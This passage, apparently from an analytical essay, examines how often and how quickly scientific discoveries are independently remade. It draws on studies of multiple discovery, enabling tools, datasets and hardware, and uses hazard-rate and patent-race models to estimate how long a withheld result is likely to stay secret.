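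The 38 per cent figure is the better guide to rediscovery, because a failed attempt shows only that somebody was looking. Even that figure includes devices that only came close, and some entries cover quite different machines. Potter counts the steam turbine as a multiple, for example, because Gustaf de Laval invented a different type two years before Charles Parsons. Schmookler's objection about broad labels applies here. Disputes between rival inventors also attract historians, so an invention with several claimants may be more likely to become famous.

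Potter's results don't support Lemley's claim that two or more teams independently produce almost all significant inventions. Even under his loosest criteria, Potter found no parallel effort for 85 of the 190 inventions. Some parallel efforts may have left no record, and others may never have begun because the first inventor had already succeeded.

### Why famous inventions have more finders

The studies allow very different amounts of time for a second finder to appear, which accounts for some of the gap between their results.

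| What the researchers counted | Time allowed for a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, 1966 | the length of the project | about 2.5% |
| Protein projects that lost after deposit | a few months | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine | the same calendar year | up to 5.6% |
| US patent interferences | overlapping applications | 0.02% |
| Patents blocking a later, failed application | about ten years | up to about 8% |
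| Historic inventions, successes and near-successes | no fixed limit | 38% |

Potter's study would count a second finder who took five years, but that person would not count as the loser of a protein race. Potter's definition of "the same invention" is also looser than a patent examiner's.

More important problems also tend to attract more teams. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with a race averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Because citations come after publication, they can't show on their own that teams entered a race because they expected the result to matter. In related work, Hill and Stein therefore predicted each protein's citations from facts available before anyone began, such as how many papers already discussed it and whether it occurs in humans. Clancy reports that proteins with higher predicted citations attracted many more teams.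 The busiest group of similar proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* explains this with a model in which the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush to avoid losing. Stein (2021) reports that scientists did finish the more promising structures faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests competition was at least partly responsible.

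Other studies provide similar but weaker evidence. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had anticipated them, even after he allowed for how many papers they had written. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patents were more likely to block a later application if other patents cited them often, if their owners kept paying the renewal fees, or if they led to lawsuits. The patent result is hard to interpret because valuable patents probably attract more imitators as well as more independent inventors.

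Multiple discovery can be rare overall and still common among famous results. Suppose a field produces 1,000 results, 950 ordinary and 50 important. If 2 per cent of the ordinary results and 40 per cent of the important ones are discovered more than once, there will be 39 multiples, or about 4 per cent of the total. A historian who studies only the important results will therefore find a rate about ten times as high as an economist who samples the whole field.

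Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk would grow back in much the same form, though its branches and twigs would not. The average rate of rediscovery probably understates the chance that others will find a result someone is considering withholding. People usually keep a result secret because they think it is important, and if outsiders can also see why it would be important, some of them are probably working on it.

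### Results that seem important only afterwards

Clancy concludes that the discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those whose importance nobody could see in advance. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a very long time before another succeeds. Mendel's work is an example, since most biologists did not see its importance even after he published it.

Potter doubts this is much of a risk. His sample includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the rate of multiples across the whole sample is still high. But he admits this is weak evidence, because he did not separate those inventions from the ones whose value was obvious beforehand. The timeline also can't include important inventions that nobody has made yet, so it would not show whether people miss many of them.

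Clancy's view is more convincing because it follows from the evidence that scientists choose problems by their expected importance. It also implies that the secret most likely to last is a result that looks unpromising until someone finds it, provided its holder does not draw attention to it by trying to suppress it.

### What happens to the search after publication

All these studies were done in a world where most discoverers publish, which leads many of their rivals to give up or change course. Hill and Stein observed part of this change. Teams that lost a race before depositing their own structure took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost afterwards. They tended to add more proteins to their papers and to write more about what the protein does than about its shape. They were also more likely to use a method that can take a published structure as a template. Many of these teams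 would probably have solved the protein unaided if the winner had not published, but this can't be proved from their finished papers.

Patent applicants seem to respond less to others' work. In 2000 the United States began publishing most patent applications eighteen months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Clancy reports that Sonja Lück and colleagues found that earlier publication reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5 to 15 per cent. Either many inventors don't search the records, or they read an earlier application and hope the examiner will approve a similar one anyway.

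The rates probably understate how many people would eventually find a withheld result, because rivals who hear nothing have no reason to stop. The size of the understatement depends on how the yearly chance of rediscovery changes over time, and so on whether new people would keep taking up the problem after the first rivals lost interest. Better evidence has to come from results that stayed hidden for years while outsiders kept working, as happened inside intelligence agencies and between scientific communities that war or politics had cut off from each other.

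## What sets the timing: prior results, instruments, data and computing power

The yearly chance that somebody rediscovers a withheld result can stay close to zero for centuries and then rise steeply within a year or two. This often happens when people gain an enabling condition, such as an earlier result, an instrument, a dataset or enough computing power. If a discovery has several enabling conditions, the last to arrive sets the earliest possible date. For any one discovery, that last missing item matters more than the size of the growing stock of knowledge that Ogburn described. Until that item is available, even the most capable people will almost certainly fail. As it spreads, many people become able to make the discovery at about the same time.

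### The telescope and sunspots

In October 1608 the spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on the telescope, but the Dutch government refused because other people already knew how to make one. In December 1610 Thomas Harriot, in England, drew sunspots he had seen through a telescope. Johannes Fabricius saw them in northern Germany early in 1611, and Christoph Scheiner saw them in Bavaria that spring. Galileo was showing them to people in Rome at about the same time, and he and Scheiner later quarrelled over who had seen them first.

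Harriot never published his drawings, which makes his a withheld discovery. The rediscovery lag was about three months, so his silence made little difference to astronomy. Ten years earlier, the lag would probably have been much longer. Discovery before the telescope was unlikely but possible, because people can sometimes see a large sunspot without one. Chinese astronomers had recorded such spots for well over a thousand years. In 1607 Johannes Kepler saw one by letting sunlight through a small hole onto paper, but he took it for the planet Mercury passing in front of the sun.

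Suppose each telescope owner has a 5 per cent chance per year of noticing the spots. The chance that at least one owner notices them within a year is about 10 per cent with two owners and about 92 per cent with fifty.

A person who controls an enabling condition can hold back every discovery that depends on it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, discovered microorganisms in the 1670s with microscopes he made himself, and he kept his way of making lenses secret. A contributor to the online discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* points out that equally powerful microscopes did not become generally available until many years later. Robert Hooke saw the microorganisms in London in 1677 with his own microscope, but he had heard about them from Leeuwenhoek's letters, so he was reproducing the discovery rather than making it independently.

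Information can reach everyone at once even more easily than an instrument can. In the mobile phone meetings that Kang and Bekkers studied, every member firm received the documents and minutes straight after each meeting, so rival firms could start on the same new problems at the same time.

### New tools and the discoveries that follow them

Sunspots are a single case, and a historian could choose others in which the instrument mattered less. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, instead studied all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022 and classed 149 of them as new methods or instruments. He also examined the ten tools that scientists used most often to make prize-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal.

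By Krauss's estimates, none of these ten tools cost more than $10,000 to develop in 2025 prices, and six cost less than $1,000. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator in 1929 for about $25, or $467 today, though his later, larger ones cost a hundred times as much. Cheap tools spread quickly and are hard to control, while an expensive tool limits how many people could make the same discovery for as long as it stays expensive.

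Krauss has also studied the time between a tool's invention and the discoveries made with it, using 761 major discoveries from Nobel records, textbooks and encyclopedias. According to AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, the gap averaged 30 years in the 1800s, but 51 per cent of the discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. In 47 per cent of the Nobel cases, the discoverers had got the tool from somebody else, so at least one other person had it, and often many did. In another 25 per cent, they had invented the tool themselves, which would have given them a longer lead if they had kept it private.

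Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) found that scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. The luck usually came soon after they began using a powerful new tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made the same finding. This gives reason to doubt Lemley's view that accidental discoveries often have only one finder and would therefore be easier to keep secret. Anyone hoping to keep an accidental result secret would need to consider who else has the tool.

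Krauss took his sample from prize committees and reference books, so he couldn't pick only the discoveries that suited his theory. According to AcademicJobs, his results also held when he changed the cutoff for a short gap. Neither precaution removes hindsight, because the sample includes only successful discoveries. It leaves out tools that led to no discovery and discoveries that people with the right tool failed to make. A better test would list new tools as they appeared and then track what their owners found or missed.

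The length of the gap also depends on which tool the historian counts from. One of Krauss's examples is the discharge tube, which Wilhelm Röntgen was using when he discovered X-rays in 1895. Physicists had been passing electricity through similar tubes for about twenty years and had probably produced X-rays without noticing. The gap is about twenty years if we count from the first such tubes, but only a few years if we count from the improved tubes of the early 1890s.

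Some tools are used too widely to explain when a discovery was made. In an earlier paper, *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss found that scientists used statistical methods in 62 per cent of major discoveries. Statistics may well be necessary for much of science, then, but their wide use can't explain why a discovery came in 1990 rather than 1960.

### Datasets and algorithms

In machine learning, computers learn a task from examples, so an advance can depend on whether suitable examples are available. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued that a lack of datasets may have held back major advances in AI more than a lack of algorithms did. He worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six well-publicised advances.

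| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov | 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| Watson's victory at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| Near-human recognition of objects in photographs | 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
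| Human-level play on 29 Atari games | 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were about eighteen years old on average and the datasets less than three. If the pattern is general, a laboratory that hides an algorithm may be hiding something others could find in the older literature, and it would gain more by hiding its data. Releasing a good public dataset lets everyone start working toward the same result at the same time.

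Six cases is a small sample, and Wissner-Gross chose them because they were famous. He dated each algorithm from an early version, although the successful systems used later variants, which makes the algorithms look older. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, so their age at the time of each advance rises mainly because the advances came progressively later. Good algorithms that lacked data would produce this pattern, but so would good algorithms that lacked fast enough computers. Wissner-Gross mentions hardware only in passing, though Deep Blue depended on custom chips that examined around 200 million chess positions per second.

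Causation may also run the other way. Researchers assemble a large dataset when they think a task has become feasible, so a recent dataset may be a sign that an advance was already close rather than its cause. The essay's case that data can set the date of an advance is plausible, but its figure of three years is too unreliable to predict the next one.

### Hardware that favours some methods

Besides setting a minimum, computing power can affect which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker used that term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that suits them badly can look like a failure, which may delay progress for years. Hooker expected the problem to get worse as manufacturers designed chips for particular kinds of calculation.

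Neural networks became practical partly because graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at the arithmetic neural networks require. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware may now be favouring the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, in the same way. Chipmakers optimise their hardware for it, so researchers may neglect rivals such as text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage in steps.

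The hardware lottery affects how long a secret is likely to last. Laboratories that buy the same chips tend to explore the same methods, so if a withheld improvement runs well on standard hardware, many people are probably close to finding it. A method that needs unusual hardware may stay secret for a long time, even if someone has already published a failed attempt at it. But when the hardware changes, many old failures become worth trying again, and the risk of rediscovery rises for all of them at once.

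### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some improvements in AI save the same proportion of computing power whatever the size of the model, while others save a larger proportion as the model grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which kind has mattered more. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000.

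Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computing they then needed. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested gave about an 8-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted nearly 22-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and a few other techniques raised the total to about 76-fold, still far short of 22,000-fold.

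Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew. The changes made since the Transformer appeared in 2017 gave much the same benefit at every size. But the Transformer's own advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, grew from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to twenty-nine-fold at a better one. When they extrapolated their results to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch to an early form of the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain.

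The other improvement that depended on scale was a rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI published a rule in 2020 that favoured bigger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results within the range OpenAI tested, but diverge for larger models. By 2023, using the better rule had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about 3.7.

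With the smaller changes included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of the total.

These figures are uncertain because the models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the estimate for 2023 extends the curves far beyond that range. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than Transformers, which may exaggerate the Transformer's lead. The two improvements still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the curves by 25 per cent. In other work from 2025 that they cite, Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage at 20 to 50 times at a medium scale, and Whitfill argued that the figure of 22,000 may be about ten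 times too high. The exact multiples are therefore doubtful, but the view that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale has reasonable support.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method of this kind may look modest in a small test, and that some may even make small models worse. Suppose a method breaks even at 10^18 operations and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase. It would make training sixteen times as efficient at 10^22 operations but only half as efficient at 10^17, so a university group that tried it at the smaller scale would reasonably give it up.

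Far more groups can run a small test than a large one. If 10,000 groups can run a small test and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of trying the right idea, about ten will find it every year. If only ten groups can run a test large enough to show the benefit, and each has the same chance, the average wait for the first discovery is about a hundred years. Large laboratories employ more people and try more ideas, so the actual wait would be shorter, but there are few enough of them that they can be counted and could perhaps reach an agreement.

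A method whose advantage grows with scale can still show an advantage in a small test. The Transformer beat the LSTM in even the smallest comparisons, which means many groups could have found it, though only a few could exploit it fully. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of a finding that was hard to make on a small budget. Once DeepMind had published it, anyone could follow the rule without paying for the experiments.

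Scale is also a temporary barrier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. A group with a thousandth of the leaders' budget would reach their present scale in about five years if its budget grew that fast. Most small groups' budgets probably grow more slowly, but cheaper chips shorten the wait for all of them.

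### Discoveries that came late

Many discoveries were made long after they became possible. Mendel's work took patience, but it required little more than peas and arithmetic, which had been available for centuries. Backpropagation also came into wide use only years after people first worked it out.

New tools may explain the timing of the discoveries that follow them, but something else has to explain when the tools themselves appear. For example, one of Krauss's own ten tools, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), makes millions of copies of a small piece of DNA, and Krauss dates it to 1985. Its inventor, Kary Mullis, whom Krauss quotes, needed only a test tube, some simple chemicals and a way to heat them. Researchers in the biochemist Har Gobind Khorana's laboratory had described the essential idea in print in 1971, but nobody developed it for more than a decade.

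New ideas don't always depend on a new tool. In a talk reproduced in Matt Rickard's *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, the physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools in the last five hundred years. He counted only seven driven by concepts, but these included the work of Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

Potter has tried to measure such delays by estimating when each major invention on a list first became reasonably straightforward to make. (Roughly) Daily reports that thirty inventions came more than a hundred years after that date, all but one of them before 1900. Of the sixty inventions made after 1900, three quarters came within ten years and none took more than fifty. Long delays seem to have become rarer, but a quarter of the later inventions still took more than ten years, and a delay of that length may be enough for someone keeping a secret.

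The recent delays are probably longer than these figures suggest, because Potter's list ends in 1970 and so omits an invention that became possible in 1950 and appeared in 1990. The starting dates are also judgements. Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions* notes that Potter used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the research, and a model trained on accounts of how an invention turned out is as subject to hindsight as a historian.

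Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, thinks people are too easily surprised by such delays. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* (The Roots of Progress), he calls it normal that more than fifty years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, and more than ten between the discovery of penicillin and its use as a drug. If he is right, a discovery may remain possible but unlikely for many years after the last enabling condition is met.

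### Judging whether a withheld result is ripe

To judge whether others are likely to make a discovery soon, one can list everything the finder used and ask when the last item became available to outsiders. If it became available last year, the absence of a rival announcement is weak evidence that others won't make the discovery soon, because the number of people able to make it is probably still growing. If outsiders have had everything they needed for twenty years and many of them wanted the answer, their failure is good evidence that the discovery is hard. If few of them wanted it, someone may make the discovery as soon as people have a reason to look.

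Timing also depends on how large and expensive the smallest experiment that would reveal the effect is. Students can find the effect by accident if the experiment fits on one graphics card or a laboratory bench. If it costs tens of millions of dollars, only a few organisations could make the discovery, and one can ask what each is working on.

It is easy to misjudge which prerequisites an invention needed if the invention is loosely defined. In another essay, *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, Crawford asks for precision about what came late, and gives the bicycle as an example of an invention that seems overdue. A medieval wheelwright could probably have built the wooden two-wheeler of 1817, which riders pushed along with their feet, but not the chain and bearings of an 1880s bicycle. Similarly, anyone who wants to know when a dangerous capability became possible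 has to specify how well it must work.

Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook conditions that mattered. Watt thought of his improved engine in 1765, but he could not get a cylinder accurate enough for a large engine until John Wilkinson developed a new boring machine in the 1770s. A discoverer who forgets such conditions, or forgets how many wrong approaches looked just as promising at the time, may publish in the mistaken belief that others are about to find the same result.

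Notes made before the discovery help correct for hindsight because they record what the finder expected and which other approaches seemed better. Another correction is to ask capable outsiders to estimate when several open problems will be solved, and to include the solved one in the list. Asking about that problem alone could reveal that somebody had solved it.

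## How long until a withheld discovery is made again: hazard and race models

The simplest way to get from a one-year chance of rediscovery to a twenty-year chance is to assume that the yearly chance never changes. This assumption can be very wrong, as the telescope's effect on the study of sunspots shows, but a constant rate is easy to calculate with and gives a baseline for judging the effect of a varying rate.

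### Turning a yearly rate into a waiting time

Let λ be the hazard rate, so that a rate of 0.1 means roughly one chance in ten per year. Over a single day the chance of rediscovery is about λ/365, and the chance that the secret lasts T years is (1 − λ/365) to the power of 365T. If we divide the time more and more finely, this approaches

e^(−λT)

If the rediscovery rate λ is 0.1 per year, a secret has a 61 per cent chance of lasting five years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten and a 14 per cent chance of lasting twenty. The mean wait is 1/λ, or ten years, and the median is 0.69/λ, or about seven years. The mean is longer because a few secrets last a very long time. Anyone who plans on having the mean of ten years has a 63 per cent chance of getting less. Engineers use the same formulas for the working life of machine parts, as in *Exponential*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards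 institute.

When the rate of rediscovery is constant, how long a discovery has been secret does not affect how much longer it is likely to stay secret. If the expected wait was ten years at the start, it is still ten years after thirty years without a rediscovery. This property is called memorylessness, and IEEE's reference page *Exponential distribution* explains that the exponential is the only continuous distribution that has it.

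Clancy turned the rates of simultaneous discovery he had collected into long-run forecasts by assuming a constant yearly chance of rediscovery. He imagined a researcher who drops a one-year project that had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of losing to a rival. At that yearly rate, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that no one else will have published the result after twenty years. For an important idea he tried 10 per cent a year, which leaves a 12 per cent chance. The table adds the waiting times for these rates, along with the rate of 0.8 per cent that he derived from blocked patent applications.

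| Chance of rediscovery each year | Median wait | Mean wait | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 86 years | 125 years | 85% |
| 2% | 34 years | 50 years | 67% |
| 3% | 23 years | 33 years | 54% |
| 10% | 7 years | 9 years | 12% |

These forecasts are sensitive to how long a project takes. If the researcher's project lasts two years instead of one, the same 2 to 3 per cent risk is spread over two years, and the chance of no rediscovery in twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. The 10 per cent is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement. He also warns that the yearly chance may rise or fall as a field develops, and that using a single rate assumes all ideas are equally likely to be rediscovered.

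### Adding competitors

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where several firms try to be the first to make an invention. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays a sum at the start that determines its hazard rate. The firms succeed or fail independently, so their rates add. If N teams each have a rate of h per year, their combined rate is Nh, and the first success takes 1/(Nh) years on average.

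Loury's race ends at the first success because the winner takes the whole prize. But if the winner hides the result, the other N − 1 teams carry on. The process is memoryless, so their wait starts afresh, and the expected rediscovery lag is 1/((N − 1)h) years.

Five teams with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year each will take two years on average to make the discovery, and the remaining four will take another two and a half to make it again. With fifty teams, the first discovery takes 0.2 years and the second another 0.2, or about ten weeks. Adding a team shortens the lag between the first and second discoveries most when there are few teams already. If a third team joins a field of two, the expected lag falls from ten years to five.

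In a large field, the lag before a withheld discovery is made again should be about as long as the time between the arrival of the last enabling condition and the original discovery.

These calculations hold each team's effort fixed, but firms adjust their spending to the competition. Loury found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals, because its chance of winning is smaller, though the first success still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980) instead assumed that firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, and found that each firm then invests more when it has more rivals. Doubling the number of teams may therefore shorten the wait by less than half or by more than half, depending on how they pay for research.

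In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) let firms change their effort during the race. She agreed with Lee and Wilde about the effect of extra rivals when a patent gives the winner full protection, but found that the effect can reverse when imitators also profit. She thought it more realistic to assume that firms stop spending when a rival wins, since they can and would abandon a race they have lost. If the winner hides its success, the other firms have no reason to stop, so they keep paying for the search that may lead to a rediscovery.

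The firms in Reinganum's model also have a deadline. They work harder as it approaches, and a firm that has not succeeded by then may conclude that the invention is impossible and give up. The chance of rediscovery would rise until the deadline and then fall to zero. A firm that would otherwise give up would keep working if it learned that somebody else had succeeded.

But news of a discovery can also make rivals stop looking for it. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) analyses a race between two firms to launch a product. Each firm can develop it with existing technology or first search for a new technology that would make development faster. Suppose that, on average, development takes ten years with the old technology, while the new technology takes five years to discover and another two to turn into a product. If the firms can see each other's progress but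 cannot copy it, both will start by searching for the new technology. Once one finds it, the other will switch to the old technology without making the discovery itself, because its rival is now likely to finish within a couple of years, which leaves no time for further research.

In this model, secrecy makes rediscovery more likely. If the first firm to find the new technology hides its success, the second cannot react and may keep searching. If the second firm puts all its effort into the search, it has a 29 per cent chance of finding the technology before the first firm's product ends the race.

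This result depends on a prize that only the first firm can win. A government that wants a weapon still benefits from being second, so news of a rival's success gives it a reason to keep going. Kim and Poggi also assume that knowing a rival has found the technology does not make it easier to find. Even commercial rivals do not always retreat. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of the Human Genome Project, a public programme to read all of human DNA. When the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003.

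### Rates that rise or jump

A memoryless model implies that a team with ten years of work behind it is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Doraszelski thought this too restrictive and let a firm's hazard rate depend on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current effort. In its simplest form, his formula is

h = au + bz

where u is current effort, z is the knowledge built up by past effort, and a and b measure how much each contributes. The memoryless models are the special case in which b is zero.

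Suppose a rival's rate of discovery depends only on its past work, starting at zero and rising by 0.02 every year. The chance that the secret lasts T years is then e^(−0.01T²), which is 78 per cent for five years, 37 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for twenty. With a constant rate of 0.1, the chance is 61 per cent for five years, the same 37 per cent for ten and 14 per cent for twenty. Compared with the constant rate, the rising rate makes rediscovery less likely in the early years and much more likely in the later ones.

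Doraszelski also allowed for forgetting, since experienced people leave and take their knowledge with them. If a team loses knowledge at a rate of a quarter per year, it can never have more than the equivalent of four years' work, and its hazard rate in this example levels off at 0.08. A holder who fears a particular rival therefore has reason to watch whether the rival's research group stays together.

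Discoveries that require several steps are also unlikely to be made again early on. Suppose a rival must complete two steps, each at a rate of 0.2 per year. The average total is ten years, but the chance of finishing within two years is only 6 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single step that takes ten years on average. If somebody publishes the answer to the first step, the two-year chance rises to 33 per cent. Publishing a harmless-looking intermediate result can therefore remove most of the holder's protection in the first few years.

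The rate can also jump when an enabling condition arrives. NIST points out that any changing rate can be approximated by a series of constant ones. The chance that a secret lasts is then e^(−H), where H is the sum of each rate multiplied by the number of years it applies. For example, if the rate is 0.01 a year for eight years and a new instrument then raises it to 0.5, the chance of lasting eight years is 92 per cent and the chance of lasting ten is 34 per cent. A constant rate of 0.1 gives a similar ten-year figure, but in this example nearly all the risk falls in the last two years.

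Extra searchers shorten the wait much less when outsiders are still waiting for an enabling condition. Suppose the condition will take ten years to arrive on average, and five outside teams will then search, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 per year. The average wait is 12 years, ten for the condition and two for the search. With fifty teams, the search takes 0.2 years on average, so ten times as many searchers shorten the total wait by only 15 per cent. Once the condition has arrived, the same increase shortens the remaining wait by 90 per cent.

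### Teams that search in the same way

The patent-race calculations assume that the teams' chances are independent, but teams that read the same papers and use the same methods tend to fail together. Suppose five teams rely on a single approach that has an even chance of being right. Each team has a rate of 0.2 if the approach is right and zero if it is wrong. Each team's average rate is still 0.1, but there is now a 50 per cent chance that no team will ever succeed, and adding another forty-five teams using the same approach would not reduce it.

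If one of the five succeeds, its success shows that their shared approach is right. The other four then have a combined rate of 0.8 per year, so the expected lag is fifteen months instead of two and a half years. Shared methods make a discovery less certain to happen at all, but easier to repeat once somebody has made it.

If the finder succeeded by abandoning the common approach, other teams may remain stuck until they abandon it too. So to estimate the lag, the holder needs to know both how many teams are working on the problem and how closely their methods resemble the one that worked.

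### Secrets that have already lasted

Some discoveries are much easier to repeat than others, and this affects what we can conclude from a secret's age. Suppose half of all secrets have a yearly rediscovery rate of 0.20 and the other half a rate of 0.01, for an initial average of 0.105. After ten years, outsiders will have found 86 per cent of the easy ones but less than 10 per cent of the hard ones. Hard ones then make up 87 per cent of those still unfound, and the average rate among them all has fallen to about 0.035, although the rate for each individual secret has not changed.

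The same thing happens in ageing populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to die or exit first, so a group's death rate can follow a different course from the risk of any individual in it.

More secrets also stay unfound under a mixture of rates than under a single rate with the same average. In this example 42 per cent remain after twenty years, against 12 per cent if every secret had a rate of 0.105. The difference could seriously affect Clancy's forecast. If every result has a 2.5 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, 60 per cent remain unfound after twenty years. But if 5 per cent of results face a 50 per cent yearly chance and nobody is looking for the rest, the average is still 2.5 per cent, and 95 per cent of results remain unfound. Almost all of the results that others are looking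 for will be rediscovered within a few years, and these are likely to include the ones that people most want to hide.

The holder of a single secret can use the same arithmetic. If he thinks at first that his secret is equally likely to be easy or hard to rediscover, ten years without news of a rediscovery should make him 87 per cent confident that it is hard, provided he would have heard of one. If the first outsider to make the discovery has an even chance of keeping quiet about it, the same ten years should make the holder only 63 per cent confident, and there is a 32 per cent chance that somebody else already has the secret.

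The length of time a discovery has stayed secret therefore cannot, on its own, show whether rediscovery is near. If secrets differ in difficulty and each has a fixed rate of rediscovery, an old secret is probably one of the hard ones. If outsiders are accumulating knowledge, they may instead be close to finding it.

### What one known lag reveals

A single case provides very little information about how long outsiders will take to repeat a similar discovery, even if the hazard rate is constant. Yet people often argue that because outsiders took four years to repeat one famous discovery, a similar one will take about four years.

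A single lag of four years only loosely constrains the mean wait, m. The chance of rediscovery within four years is 1 − e^(−4/m), which falls to 2.5 per cent when m rises to 158 years. The chance that a secret lasts at least four years is e^(−4/m), which falls to 2.5 per cent when m drops to about 1.1 years. The 95 per cent interval for the mean therefore runs from about 1 year to 158 years.

The lag of nineteen years and four months between Darwin and Wallace is compatible with a mean lag anywhere from 5 to about 760 years. More cases narrow this range slowly. Ten lags averaging four years give an interval of 2.3 to 8.3 years, and a hundred with the same average give 3.3 to 4.9. These intervals hold only if all the cases have the same underlying rate, which is implausible for a hundred different discoveries.

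A secret that nobody has yet rediscovered also provides some evidence about the rate of rediscovery. After twenty years without rediscovery, a constant rate above 0.15 a year is implausible, because the secret would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. But a rate of 0.15 a year means an average wait of less than seven years, so two decades without rediscovery cannot rule out a fairly high future risk.

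Historians also see only the lags that have ended. Suppose the true mean is twenty years, and someone checks a hundred secrets ten years after their discovery. About 39 will have been found again, with an average lag of 4.6 years. Anyone who averages only those cases will think rediscovery is more than four times as fast as it is. Historians can correct this by adding the time that the other 61 have lasted so far and dividing the total by the number of rediscoveries, which gives (39 × 4.6 + 61 × 10) / 39, or about twenty years. To do this, they need a list of the discoveries that have not yet been made again.

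### Whether a defence will be ready first

If a defence against a withheld result takes D years to prepare, the chance that it is ready before outsiders rediscover the result is e^(−λD). For a three-year defence, that chance is 74 per cent if λ, the rate of rediscovery, is 0.1 per year and 22 per cent if it is 0.5.

Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 a year is equivalent to having five times as many independent searchers. If they are divided into five equal groups, each group has a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing in three years, and the chance that all five find nothing is 0.74 to the power of five, or 22 per cent. With ten times as many searchers again, the rate would be 5 a year, and the chance would fall to less than one in a million. A modest error in the estimated number of competitors may not matter when a secret is almost certain to last or almost certain not to, but it can change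 the forecast substantially in between.

The average time to rediscovery is a poor deadline for the defenders. If rediscovery happens at a constant rate and takes three years on average, a defence that also takes three years has only a 37 per cent chance of being ready in time. To have a 90 per cent chance, the defenders would need to finish in about a year if the rate is 0.1 per year, and in about eleven weeks if it is 0.5 per year.

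Defences are seldom finished on schedule. If the time to build one is random, with a constant rate of completion and a mean of three years, the defenders are in the same position as a firm in Loury's patent race. Their chance of finishing first is their rate divided by the sum of their rate and the outsiders' rate. This is 77 per cent when outsiders have a rate of 0.1 a year and 40 per cent when they have a rate of 0.5. The second figure is higher than the 22 per cent for a defence that takes exactly three years, because the defenders may finish early. Most real projects have a minimum duration, so 22 per cent is often the safer figure to use.

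The rate in these calculations should include only outsiders who would misuse the result or publish it. But if a defence needs outside help, the holder may have to tell more people, and the calculations must then add the chance of a leak to the chance of rediscovery.

If the knowledge matters for M years, the chance that withholding it prevents rediscovery during that time, rather than just delaying it, is e^(−λM), where 1/λ is the mean wait. For a 95 per cent chance, the mean wait has to be about twenty times as long as M. With a mean wait of forty years, a software flaw that matters for two years has about a 95 per cent chance of staying secret throughout, but a poison recipe that matters for a century has only an 8 per cent chance.

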